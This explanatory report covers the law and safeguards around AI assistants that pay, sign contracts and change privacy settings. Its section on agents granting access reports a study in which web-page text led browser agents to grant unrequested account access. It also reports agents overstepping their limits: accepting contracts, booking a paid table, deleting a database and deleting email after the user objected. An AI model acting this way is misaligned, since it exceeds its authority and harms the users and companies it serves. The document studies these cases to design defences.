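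The company might recover the £4,800 under the UK's reimbursement rules for scams in which the victim authorises the payment. Since October 2024, these rules have protected consumers, small charities, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a low turnover, up to £85,000 per claim. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) counted 126,000 scam claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier.

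These rules assume that the fraudster deceived a person. If the manager read the false invoice and approved the payment, a small enough company has a reasonable claim. But if the assistant paid from a budget without anyone seeing the invoice, the company would have to argue that deceiving its software counts as deceiving the company. Pinsent Masons expects regulators will need to extend the scheme to agents that fraudsters manipulate, for example through prompt injection. Until they do, a company that lets its assistant pay without asking loses the manager's check and may also lose its best route to a refund.

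## Can an AI agent sign a contract, and who must approve it?

In the same week as the invoice, the supplier sent the company a renewal contract. Suppose the contract commits the company to buying £4,800 of goods a month for two years, £115,200 in all, and changes the clause on liability for faulty goods. A payment is over once the money arrives, but this contract would create duties for two years. The supplier might also order stock or turn away other customers because of it.

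Contracts also lack a single point where the company can require approval. Money leaves the company's account only through the bank, so the company can control payments by guarding one credential. But two parties can usually make a contract by exchanging an offer and an acceptance in almost any form, including two short emails. If the assistant accepts the renewal without approval, the supplier may still have a contract it can enforce.

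### Contracts that no human reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, settled for most of the US that software can form contracts. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, reports that 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it. Under *Section 14*, Massachusetts's version of the central rule, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

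UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates actions or responds to records without review by an individual, and Proskauer thinks today's AI agents arguably qualify. But the Act applies only to parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and it removes only the objection that no human took part. Courts still use ordinary contract law to decide whether the assistant's email was an acceptance and what the terms mean. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

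A contract normally requires an intention to make it. Under UETA's official comments, that intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". The law firm Proskauer points out that one party may program the machine and another use it. For example, a developer could build an assistant that favours the developer's commercial partners over cheaper suppliers. The firm doubts that this bias alone would release the user from a purchase.

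UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. A court attributes an automated step to a party by following any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the step to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

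Neither text requires anyone at the company to approve the renewal. The company has to make that rule itself.

### Whose signature is it?

EU law is stricter about some kinds of signature. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, an advanced electronic signature must:

- be uniquely linked to the signatory;
- be capable of identifying the signatory;
- use signature creation data, typically a secret cryptographic key, that can be relied on with high confidence to be under the signatory's "sole control";
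- reveal any later change to the signed data.

The last requirement, that any later change to the signed data be detectable, serves the same purpose as the fingerprint on an approved payment. The third requires the signatory to have sole control of the signing key. Under eIDAS a signatory is a human being, so the assistant cannot be one. If the assistant can use the manager's key at any time, the manager probably does not have sole control of it.

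The assistant's acceptance could still be binding. Most contracts do not need an advanced signature, and a court cannot reject a simpler one just because it is simpler. The manager's typed name under "agreed" could be enough. Losing sole control of the key would weaken the supplier's proof of who signed, but it would not necessarily undo the deal.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency deals with one party, the agent, making contracts for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the US rules, which recognise two main kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. Apparent authority exists if a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable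 to the principal's own words or conduct.

A company's approval limit may not protect it from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit. Suppose a human clerk may approve orders of up to £5,000, but the company has for years honoured every renewal the clerk has signed. If the clerk now signs the £115,200 renewal, the clerk does so without actual authority and breaches a duty to the company, which can discipline the clerk or claim damages. But the supplier can probably enforce the contract if it knew nothing of the limit and reasonably relied on the earlier renewals.

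Apparent authority has limits. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, so an email in which the assistant claims to have signing power would not be enough by itself. The New York State Bar Association (2020) sets out an instruction requiring anyone dealing with an agent to make reasonable efforts to learn the real scope of its authority. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park after someone other than the parent had signed the waiver. The court refused to hold, on the evidence so far, that the park was entitled to rely on that person's apparent authority.

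### A tool or a representative

These rules are hard to apply to AI agents because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. She still thinks apparent authority could help make a company liable if it presents such a tool to outsiders.

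Mik objects that the doctrine may be unnecessary, since a company is already responsible for its tools. It may also not apply, because a customer using a shop's chatbot may not see the bot and the shop as two parties. When Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, a Canadian tribunal treated the bot as part of the airline's website.

*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) gives a European account that is more favourable to users. Under this account, the agent can bind the user only within the authority the user gave it, unless apparent authority extends that authority. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the user can generally refuse the contract.

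For the renewal, the two approaches would often lead to the same result. A company that gives its assistant a mailbox, lets it negotiate and honours what it agrees has probably created apparent authority anyway. The results differ if the company did nothing to suggest that the assistant had authority. For example, an assistant assigned only to research prices might open an account on a new supplier's website and place an order. The order looks like the company's own act if the assistant is a tool, but if the assistant is treated like a representative, the company has a good argument that nobody authorised the order.

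Recent US law leans towards holding the user responsible. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports a ruling that the person who directs an agent into a password-protected website is responsible for the access, though the case did not concern contracts. According to Vogel's *EqualAI CEO* (2026), California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A company would be wise to assume it will have to honour what its assistant agrees to.

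It also has no remedy against the software, as it had against the clerk, because software owes no duties and has no money. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) argues that software design can address several of the problems agency law deals with, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. For example, an assistant that has no means of sending an acceptance doesn't need the threat of a lawsuit to stop it from accepting an offer.

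### Working through the renewal

| What the assistant does | May it do this alone? |
|---|---|
| Opens the renewal and last year's contract | Yes |
| Lists the differences for the manager | Yes |
| Writes proposed edits in a private draft | Yes |
| Sends those edits to the supplier | No, the manager releases them |
| Signs, replies "agreed" or clicks "accept" | No, a named person accepts |

Edits the assistant sends to a supplier can be an offer if they propose definite terms. If the assistant writes "we will take two years at 3% less" and the supplier replies "accepted", the company may have a contract even though the assistant accepted nothing. The manager should check the edits and mark them "subject to contract", a phrase English lawyers use to show that negotiations are not yet binding.

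Even reading might have legal consequences. Agency law can treat a principal as knowing material facts that its agent knows. DeMott considers whether courts could extend this to AI. If they did, they might treat the company as knowing about the new liability clause once the assistant had opened the contract. Mik urges caution because the doctrine was developed for human knowledge. The possibility is still a reason to have the assistant report what it finds instead of just filing it.

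The person who accepts needs the authority to commit the company to £115,200 and enough knowledge to judge the liability clause. If no one person has both, the finance manager could approve the price and a director or lawyer could approve the clause. An ordinary document-comparison program can show them every change, so they don't have to rely on the assistant's list.

### Accepting by accident

Suppose the company blocks the assistant from its electronic signing service but lets it answer routine email. The supplier writes, "Are you happy to go ahead on the attached terms?" The assistant replies, "Agreed, thanks", and adds the manager's name. The message doesn't pass through the signing service's approval gate, and the email tool sends it like any other reply. In most US states, a typed name can be a signature if the sender meant it as one, and the supplier will argue that the company did.

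The assistant can also commit the company by clicking a button. While checking a delivery date on the supplier's ordering site, it might have to accept new terms to continue, and those terms might include the renewal. Proskauer notes that a click on "I Agree" may work as an electronic signature, provided the user had proper notice of the terms and assented to them. The company could dispute the notice and the assent, but only after the assistant had clicked.

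Vogel describes a similar case on a small scale. Jason Yeh, an investor, asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

Searching outgoing mail for words such as "agreed" would catch some of these mistakes, but it would miss "that works for us", which can mean the same thing. It would be safer to hold every message to a supplier with an open offer for approval, except fixed replies that a person has written beforehand. One could read: "We have received your draft. Only our director can accept it, by signing." Fixed replies reduce the number of approval requests without letting the model choose the words. For websites, the company could block the assistant from accepting terms and have a person create any account it needs.

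Requiring approval for outgoing actions cannot prevent a contract from renewing automatically, because the renewal requires no action. If last year's contract renews unless the company objects by 30 November, an assistant can make the company miss its chance to object just by archiving the reminder. Someone needs to put the deadline in a calendar that the assistant cannot edit.

### Comparing the remedies

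| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person holds the signing key | Formal signatures by the assistant | Emails and clicks |
| The company tells suppliers the assistant's limits | A supplier's claim that it believed the assistant had authority | Suppliers that never received the notice |
| A named person confirms the final text | Late changes and unapproved terms | Careless approval, and acceptance by another route |
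| A right to undo mistakes | Some errors after the event | Most errors by the company's own assistant |

The signing key and the named confirmation work best together. As with payments, the signing program should act only on the exact text that the person approved. Proskauer expects that people who get used to their assistants will start approving transactions without checking them carefully, much as users of coding agents have.

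#### Telling the other side

If a company notifies a supplier in writing that its assistant cannot accept contracts, the supplier will struggle to show that it reasonably believed otherwise. The company must then act consistently, because if it honours three deals that the assistant made in breach of the notice, the supplier may reasonably think the policy has changed. The company must also notify the supplier when it withdraws a permission, because under the Restatement apparent authority can outlast actual authority.

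Software could give the notice. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed credentials that identify an agent, its user and the limits of its permission. A supplier's system could check the credential before dealing with the agent, instead of relying on appearances. Rida says the EU's digital identity wallet could hold a similar statement, such as permission to buy up to €100 for a named person, though the wallet's rollout is gradual. Credentials don't help if the supplier's sales staff reply to an agent's email without checking them.

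An agreed procedure is stronger than a notice. The company and the supplier could agree in their main contract that only a named director's signature can renew or change it. UNCITRAL's Model Law gives effect to procedures the parties have agreed for deciding to whom an automated action is attributed. In some legal systems, the parties' later conduct can override a signature clause like this one, and the clause does not bind a supplier that has not yet signed a contract containing it.

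#### Undoing the deal

Rights to undo mistakes mostly protect people who are dealing with another party's machine. South and colleagues explain that UETA can excuse an individual who makes an error with an electronic agent that offers no reasonable way to correct it. The individual must act promptly and must not keep the benefit. This rule does not apply if the company's own assistant misreads the renewal, so the company has to rely on the contract or the general law of mistake.

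The Model Law offers countries an optional rule for surprises. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.

Two of Proskauer's hypotheticals show how this might work. In the first, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs. A shop that normally sells this customer two boxes could be expected to query the order, so the user may not be held to it. In the second, a user asks for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair for £250. This looks like an ordinary sale to the shop, so the second condition is probably not met.

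The first condition, that the company could not have expected the agent to exceed its instructions, may also become harder to meet as it becomes common knowledge that agents do this. The rule can cover interference by outsiders, so it might help if an instruction hidden in a document caused the acceptance, but only if the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong. If the assistant accepts a renewal at an ordinary price, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a problem.

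The company could instead negotiate a cancellation clause, such as one that gives a director five working days to cancel any renewal. The supplier would probably want to delay ordering stock until that period ends. The clause helps only if the director learns of the acceptance in time, so the supplier should send its confirmation to the director, not to the inbox the assistant manages.

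## Why do privacy changes need their own approval?

The supplier had also asked to see one of the company's private folders. Sharing it would involve no payment or contract, so neither a spending limit nor a signing key would stop the assistant. Unlike a £4,800 payment, a new sharing setting, an accepted consent notice or a newly connected account can let someone, possibly the assistant itself, read more from then on.

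Suppose the company lets the assistant read only the invoices folder, but also lets it manage sharing across the whole drive. The assistant can add its own account to the personnel folder and then open it. In practice, an agent can read any file whose permissions it may change, as well as the files it may already read. Narrowing its read access therefore does little to limit what it can read if it can still change permissions on most files.

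Vaibhav Antil, who runs the privacy software company Privado, proposes "permission inheritance" in ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, meaning that AI assistants should not be able to edit settings their users cannot. This keeps an assistant within its user's powers, but a manager who set up a drive can probably share every folder on it, so the manager's assistant could too.

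### Tightening, loosening and new access

| Change | Example | Who should release it |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Removing a former contractor from a folder | The assistant, if someone can fully undo the change |
| Loosening | Sharing the folder with the supplier | A person responsible for the data |
| New access for the agent | Connecting the assistant to the payroll system | A person, on a screen the assistant cannot operate |

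A change is a tightening only if every person or program that can read the data afterwards could already read it before. If the assistant removes three employees from a folder and adds the supplier, fewer people can open it, but the change is still a loosening because the supplier gains access.

Tightening privacy settings needs the least supervision because mistakes tend to get noticed. People will complain if they lose access to a folder they need, but they have no reason to if they gain access by mistake. Asking about every tightening would also add to the requests that people already approve with little attention.

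Giving the agent new access needs the most care, because it increases the damage that any later mistake or prompt injection can do. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends that a human validate high-risk actions that change authentication, and that elevated permissions expire.

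Tightening access can still do harm. Suppose the assistant removes the bookkeeper's access to the supplier folder the day before a tax return is due, because the bookkeeper has not opened it for months. The bookkeeper loses an hour, and the manager restores the access. A notice to both of them with an "undo" button would be enough protection here.

If the assistant shortens the mailbox's retention period from seven years to thirty days, the system erases the old invoices and an undo button cannot bring them back. The change looks like good privacy practice, and nobody gains access to the data. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which also has a UK version, counts accidental destruction of personal data through a security failure as a breach, just like disclosure. The AEPD lists permanent deletion among the irreversible actions that should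 wait for human approval.

The assistant could remove the director from the list of approvers, or the manager from the drive's administrators. Neither change gives anyone new access, but both leave fewer people able to stop the assistant. So it should tighten privacy settings without approval only if someone can fully reverse the change and the change doesn't affect administrators, approvers or logs.

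### Closing the folder again

Suppose the assistant shares the folder with the supplier at 10:00, the supplier downloads it at 10:05 and the manager revokes its access at 10:30. The supplier still has a copy of the prices the company pays the supplier's competitors. It could promise to delete the copy, but the company could not check, and the supplier's sales staff may already have read it.

A payment can be just as final in practice, because a fraudster may move the money before the bank reacts. But if the bank or an insurer pays the company £4,800, that replaces the lost money even if the fraudster keeps the original sum. Nobody can restore lost secrecy, although a court might award compensation for it.

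Closing the shared folder restores secrecy if nobody has opened it. The company could therefore hold every new share with outsiders for an hour while the drive alerts the folder's owner. The owner should also approve named files instead of a folder, because a shared folder exposes whatever colleagues save there later.

### Agents that grant access nobody asked for

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead a browser agent to grant access its user had never requested. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and worked on a simulated service where they were signed in as the user. In one scenario, the unrequested action gave an outside program access to an account. In the other, it registered a web address to receive the account's future billing events.

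Without a defence, the action went through in all 73 attack runs. When the page carried a harmless note instead, none of 92 runs attempted it. Hossen also tried instructing Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise a grant, but 7 of 10 attacks on the access screen still succeeded. Only 1 of 10 succeeded against the same instruction when the pages were worded differently, so a company that tested the instruction on one website could badly misjudge how well it would work on another.

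Hossen then put the check in the service. Before the agent starts, the software sets exactly what the user's task allows, such as which program may have access to which account, and the service rejects any other grant. With this check on, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected them all. All 73 runs in which the user had asked for the action succeeded.

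The check also caught a subtler error. When the user authorised access to one account and the request on the page was for another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 never made this mistake.

These results are strong evidence for putting the gate where the permission takes effect, but they depend on a correct list of allowed grants. Hossen wrote the scenarios and so knew the right list. An office would have to work it out from a request like "deal with this week's invoices", and the outside service would have to agree to check it. The simulated service also never asked the user to log in again or confirm the grant on another device. A real service that did would be harder to fool, unless the assistant could read the confirmation code.

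### What the GDPR counts as consent

Many privacy changes take the form of consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it.

People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal ends permission for future use of the data but does not make earlier use unlawful. It can also be slow to take effect. Harry Varatharasan of the identity-checking company ComplyCube warns in ITPro of agents whose "authority is stale", because a token may keep working for hours after someone has revoked the permission behind it. A company that disconnects its assistant from a service should therefore cancel the token too.

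The GDPR also requires organisations to use default settings that prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. If the supplier folder contains personal data, a drive that opens every new link to "anyone with the link" would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The GDPR does not specify whether a click by someone's AI agent counts as their intervention. It would be strange to count a click the person never asked for, since the rule is meant to make wide exposure a deliberate choice.

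### Can an agent consent for someone?

The GDPR does not mention AI agents, so whether consent given through one is valid depends on the regulation's definition of consent. Suppose a company identifies itself in its website's notice and explains what it will do with the data. If the manager reads the notice and tells the assistant to accept, the assistant is only passing on the manager's decision, and the consent is probably valid.

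A standing instruction such as "accept cookies for statistics" is more doubtful as consent. Under one GDPR recital, people can express consent by choosing technical settings. But under another, they should know at least who wants their data and for what purposes, and the manager cannot know this about websites the assistant has not yet visited. If the manager gave no instruction and the assistant chose for itself, there is no indication of the manager's wishes.

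Refusing consent is much easier to leave to an agent than giving it, because an organisation that needs consent has none until someone gives it. An agent that clicks "reject", or ignores the notice, leaves the person's legal position unchanged. A sensible default is therefore to let the agent refuse alone but make it ask before accepting.

The AEPD takes a similar position on agents giving consent for users. It warns that they might do so by mistake, because of an attack or in exchange for access to a service such as news. It considers that new relationships with outside services could be lawful if users are not mistaken about whom they are dealing with, and if agents are not allowed to consent automatically "without some kind of control". Even if a consent is invalid, that may not protect the user much in practice, because the website registers an ordinary click and starts collecting data.

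#### How agents have handled cookie notices

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models, all now long superseded, on three designs of cookie notice. Each model met each design ten times.

| Cookie notice | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box that blocked the page until answered | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
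| Box with sensational, conflicting claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No model opened the detailed settings, where a user could have refused some or all of the tracking. The models avoided the obviously manipulative notice, but two of them accepted tracking every time it was offered in a footer they could have ignored. Each cell had only ten trials, but results this uniform are unlikely to be chance.

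*BrowserArena* (2025) gave each of several models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably shows a privacy notice. R1, which could not process images, apparently never noticed that the notice was blocking part of the page, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. The experiment counted how often models closed the notice, not whether they accepted or refused. Newer models may well do better on both tests, but Hossen's results show that a model that notices an access request may still not refuse it.

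The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), would like agents to handle privacy choices for their users. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* reports a survey in which two in five UK adults admitted that they never read cookie policies or settings, and suggests agents that compare a website's statements with their user's preferences. Most of the benefit would come from refusals, which an agent can safely make alone.

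### California's agents and signals

California relies more on opting out than on asking for consent first, and its consumer privacy law expressly lets an "authorised agent" make requests on a consumer's behalf. The agent must be a person or a business, so an AI program doesn't qualify, though the company that runs it could.

The law lets businesses check some requests more closely than others. An authorised agent needs a consumer's signed permission to opt them out of the sale of their data. For a request to see, correct or delete data, the business may also ask the consumer to prove their identity or confirm the permission directly. The extra check makes sense because an opt-out only restricts the sale of data, whereas a request to see data can give the agent a copy and a deletion may be permanent.

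Consumers can also set their browser to send an opt-out signal to every website they visit, and businesses covered by the law must honour it. From January 2027, browsers must offer this setting. The signal suits agents because it can only be used to opt out, so an agent that sends it gains no power to consent.

An agent can correctly refuse tracking on its user's behalf and still fail to stop it, because many websites ignore the refusal. According to ITPro, 87% of US sites ignored users' opt-out signals after Google removed a privacy control from its analytics service in June 2026, up from 81% before. In Europe, 56% of sites kept tracking people who had rejected cookies.

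### The other people in the inbox

The manager's authority to spend the company's money does not extend to consenting for the people in its files. The folder the supplier wants to see might include customers' addresses or an employee's medical note. The manager's approval would show that the company chose to share this information, but not that it had a lawful reason to.

The same problem arises before the assistant shares anything, because the supplier's staff who write to the company never agreed to let an AI system read their messages. The GDPR allows legal grounds other than consent, so the company need not ask each of them. The most likely ground is legitimate interests, which requires the company to show that reading the messages is necessary for a genuine purpose and that the writers' interests do not outweigh that purpose. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*,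 organisations that obtain personal information from other sources must also tell the people concerned within a reasonable period.

Requiring approval for actions does not protect the people whose messages the assistant reads. Protecting them depends on limiting what data it can access. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list and process everyone's details, or ask the organiser about that one employee. The office assistant could likewise search for messages containing an invoice number instead of reading the whole inbox.

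Separate permissions can also combine into a new use of someone's data. ITPro describes an agent that is allowed to read customer records and write to a marketing platform. Once it copies customers' details to the platform, the company is using them in a way that nobody agreed to. The GDPR exempts a household's purely personal activities, but the exemption does not cover the company that supplies the assistant.

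### What the AEPD and the ICO advise

On 27 October 2026, the AEPD followed its February guide for organisations with ten recommendations for users. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* distinguishes reading from sending, changing or deleting. It tells users to turn on confirmation for sending, publishing, sharing, deleting, paying, entering contracts and accepting terms. It also advises against "always allow" unless the permission is necessary and the user understands its scope. It adds that limits written in an instruction can guide an agent but do not replace permissions and confirmations.

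This list agrees with the approach above on loosening and deletion, and does not single out changes that only reduce access. Its advice that users should actually read what they approve is correct but weaker, because the experiments on approval suggest that many will not. The February guide is more realistic, because it asks organisations to check that reviewers have enough authority, independence, information and time for each decision. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check separately.

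The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026 and called it "early thoughts". The ICO says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information, and should not give agents access to data just because it might be useful later. Organisations can also configure agents to ask before opening certain personal information, so that reading requires approval as well as acting. The ICO doubts that members of the public can maintain such controls without help, so it expects suppliers to build good governance into an agent before they sell it.

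Britain is preparing more detailed rules. In October, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator then gave firms until 20 November to submit evidence on agents, including on security, logging and who counts as responsible for the data. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

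## What do laws and official guidance require?

Payment law separates reading a bank account from paying from it, but the rules for other kinds of agent rarely divide an agent's powers this way. Most of them ask for one of four things:

- a person who can intervene, for example by stopping the assistant;
- a person who decides, so that nothing important rests on the assistant's judgement alone;
- two people who confirm the same result;
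- consent from both the user and the platform on which the agent acts.

Some of these texts are law and others are only advice.

| Text | Main demand | Law or advice | Does it separate data access from action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person who can intervene, and two who confirm some biometric matches | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 | No, except that the biometric rule restricts acting on a match |
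| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who decides, in some cases that affect individuals | Law | No |
| China's Implementation Opinions on agents | The user has the final say | Government policy | No, it sorts decisions |
| Chinese industry guidelines of December 2025 | Agents must not bypass an app's own checks | Advice | Not directly |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limits on agents, and human approval at important points | Advice | Partly, as it suggests limits on both tools and data |
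| UK regulators' joint paper | Clear thresholds for human approval | Discussion paper | It mentions limits on each but requires neither |

### A person who can intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into some regulated products. An assistant that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that pays suppliers probably is not.

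The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
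- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an action beforehand. An AI recruitment assistant could email rejections to applicants without approval and might still comply if a manager could monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it.

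Being able to stop an agent is also less useful when the agent works fast. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, which would have left a person almost no time to press a stop button. In the OpenClaw case, the user had time to send four messages, but the agent kept deleting email. A stop control that only sends the model another message would therefore be a poor way to meet the "safe state" requirement. The control should cut off the agent's credentials or shut down its software.

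Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Anthropic's testers had a working button for refusing commands, but they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones they saw. Overseeing a system "effectively", as the article requires, may take more than a button. A company could test its own oversight by planting a few wrong actions and counting how many its staff stop.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A company that buys a recruitment assistant today has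 no duties under Article 14 yet, but it may well still be using the assistant when they begin.

### Two people who confirm

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is close to NIST's two-person control. The rule sensibly requires confirmation only before acting on a match, so the system can still search freely.

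The two people don't have to be very independent of each other. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. Two guards in one control room could look at the same blurred picture and confirm the same wrong match. The word "separately" should at least rule out one guard asking the other "that's him, isn't it?", as happens in a primed check in a hospital. But the recital also accepts automatic log entries as a record of the two checks, and these can't show how carefully the second guard looked.

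EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people whom an error could harm most may not get the second check.

### A person who decides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, such as loan refusals, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result, so a human may become involved only after the decision and only if the person asks.

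The right under Article 22 belongs to the person the decision affects, who is often not the agent's user. Paying £4,800 to a supplier company is not a decision about an individual, so the finance manager cannot rely on that right. Article 22 could apply if the assistant turned down job applicants or refused a customer something important.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 if a person approves it at the end. European data protection regulators have advised since 2018 that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an assistant reads 60 job applications and recommends rejecting 50, a manager who approves all 50 rejections in ten minutes spends an average of twelve seconds on each. That is probably too little to count as human involvement, even if every approval is logged.

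Even with more time, the manager may not be the one making the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an assistant's ranking of applicants might be the decision if the manager nearly always follows it.

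Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR alongside the AI Act, but the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and it treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

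### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision. They do not assign particular actions to each kind, so the examples below are only illustrations.

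| Kind of decision | How it might apply to the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Changing who can approve payments |
| Requires the user's authorisation | Paying the £4,800 |
| Left to the agent | Sorting the week's invoices |

This sorts decisions by who makes them, not by whether the agent reads or acts, so opening a personnel file could fall into any of the three categories. That is an advantage over a rule that covers only actions.

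Users must also keep the right to know what an agent does on its own, and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over it. If the assistant sorts an invoice into the wrong folder, the manager can move it back, but the final say is little use once a payment has reached a fraudster. A company that takes this principle seriously would therefore have to put hard-to-reverse actions in a class that involves the user beforehand.

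The Opinions also do not specify whether the user must authorise each payment or can authorise all of them at once. If one click on "always allow" is enough, a decision in the middle class soon becomes one left to the agent.

#### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

China's guidelines on AI agents appear to be policy rather than law. The chapter that contains the three classes sets no penalties, and much of it directs officials and industry to develop, study or explore something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, calls the document "implementation guidelines".

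Companies may still face binding duties from other rules. For sensitive sectors, the Opinions call for regulators to decide where agents may operate and to use filing requirements, testing and product recalls, in accordance with existing laws and standards. They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. They treat office work more lightly, relying mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A Chinese company whose office assistant ignored the three classes would therefore probably run into trouble under a platform's rules before it did under the Opinions.

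China's government wants AI agents to be widely used but kept under control. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and privacy leaks among the risks. It also cites a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

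### Advice from Singapore and Britain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data, and to define the significant points at which a human must approve. This is closer to dual authorisation than either Article 14 or Article 22. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's "bottom-up approach" with China's top-down one.

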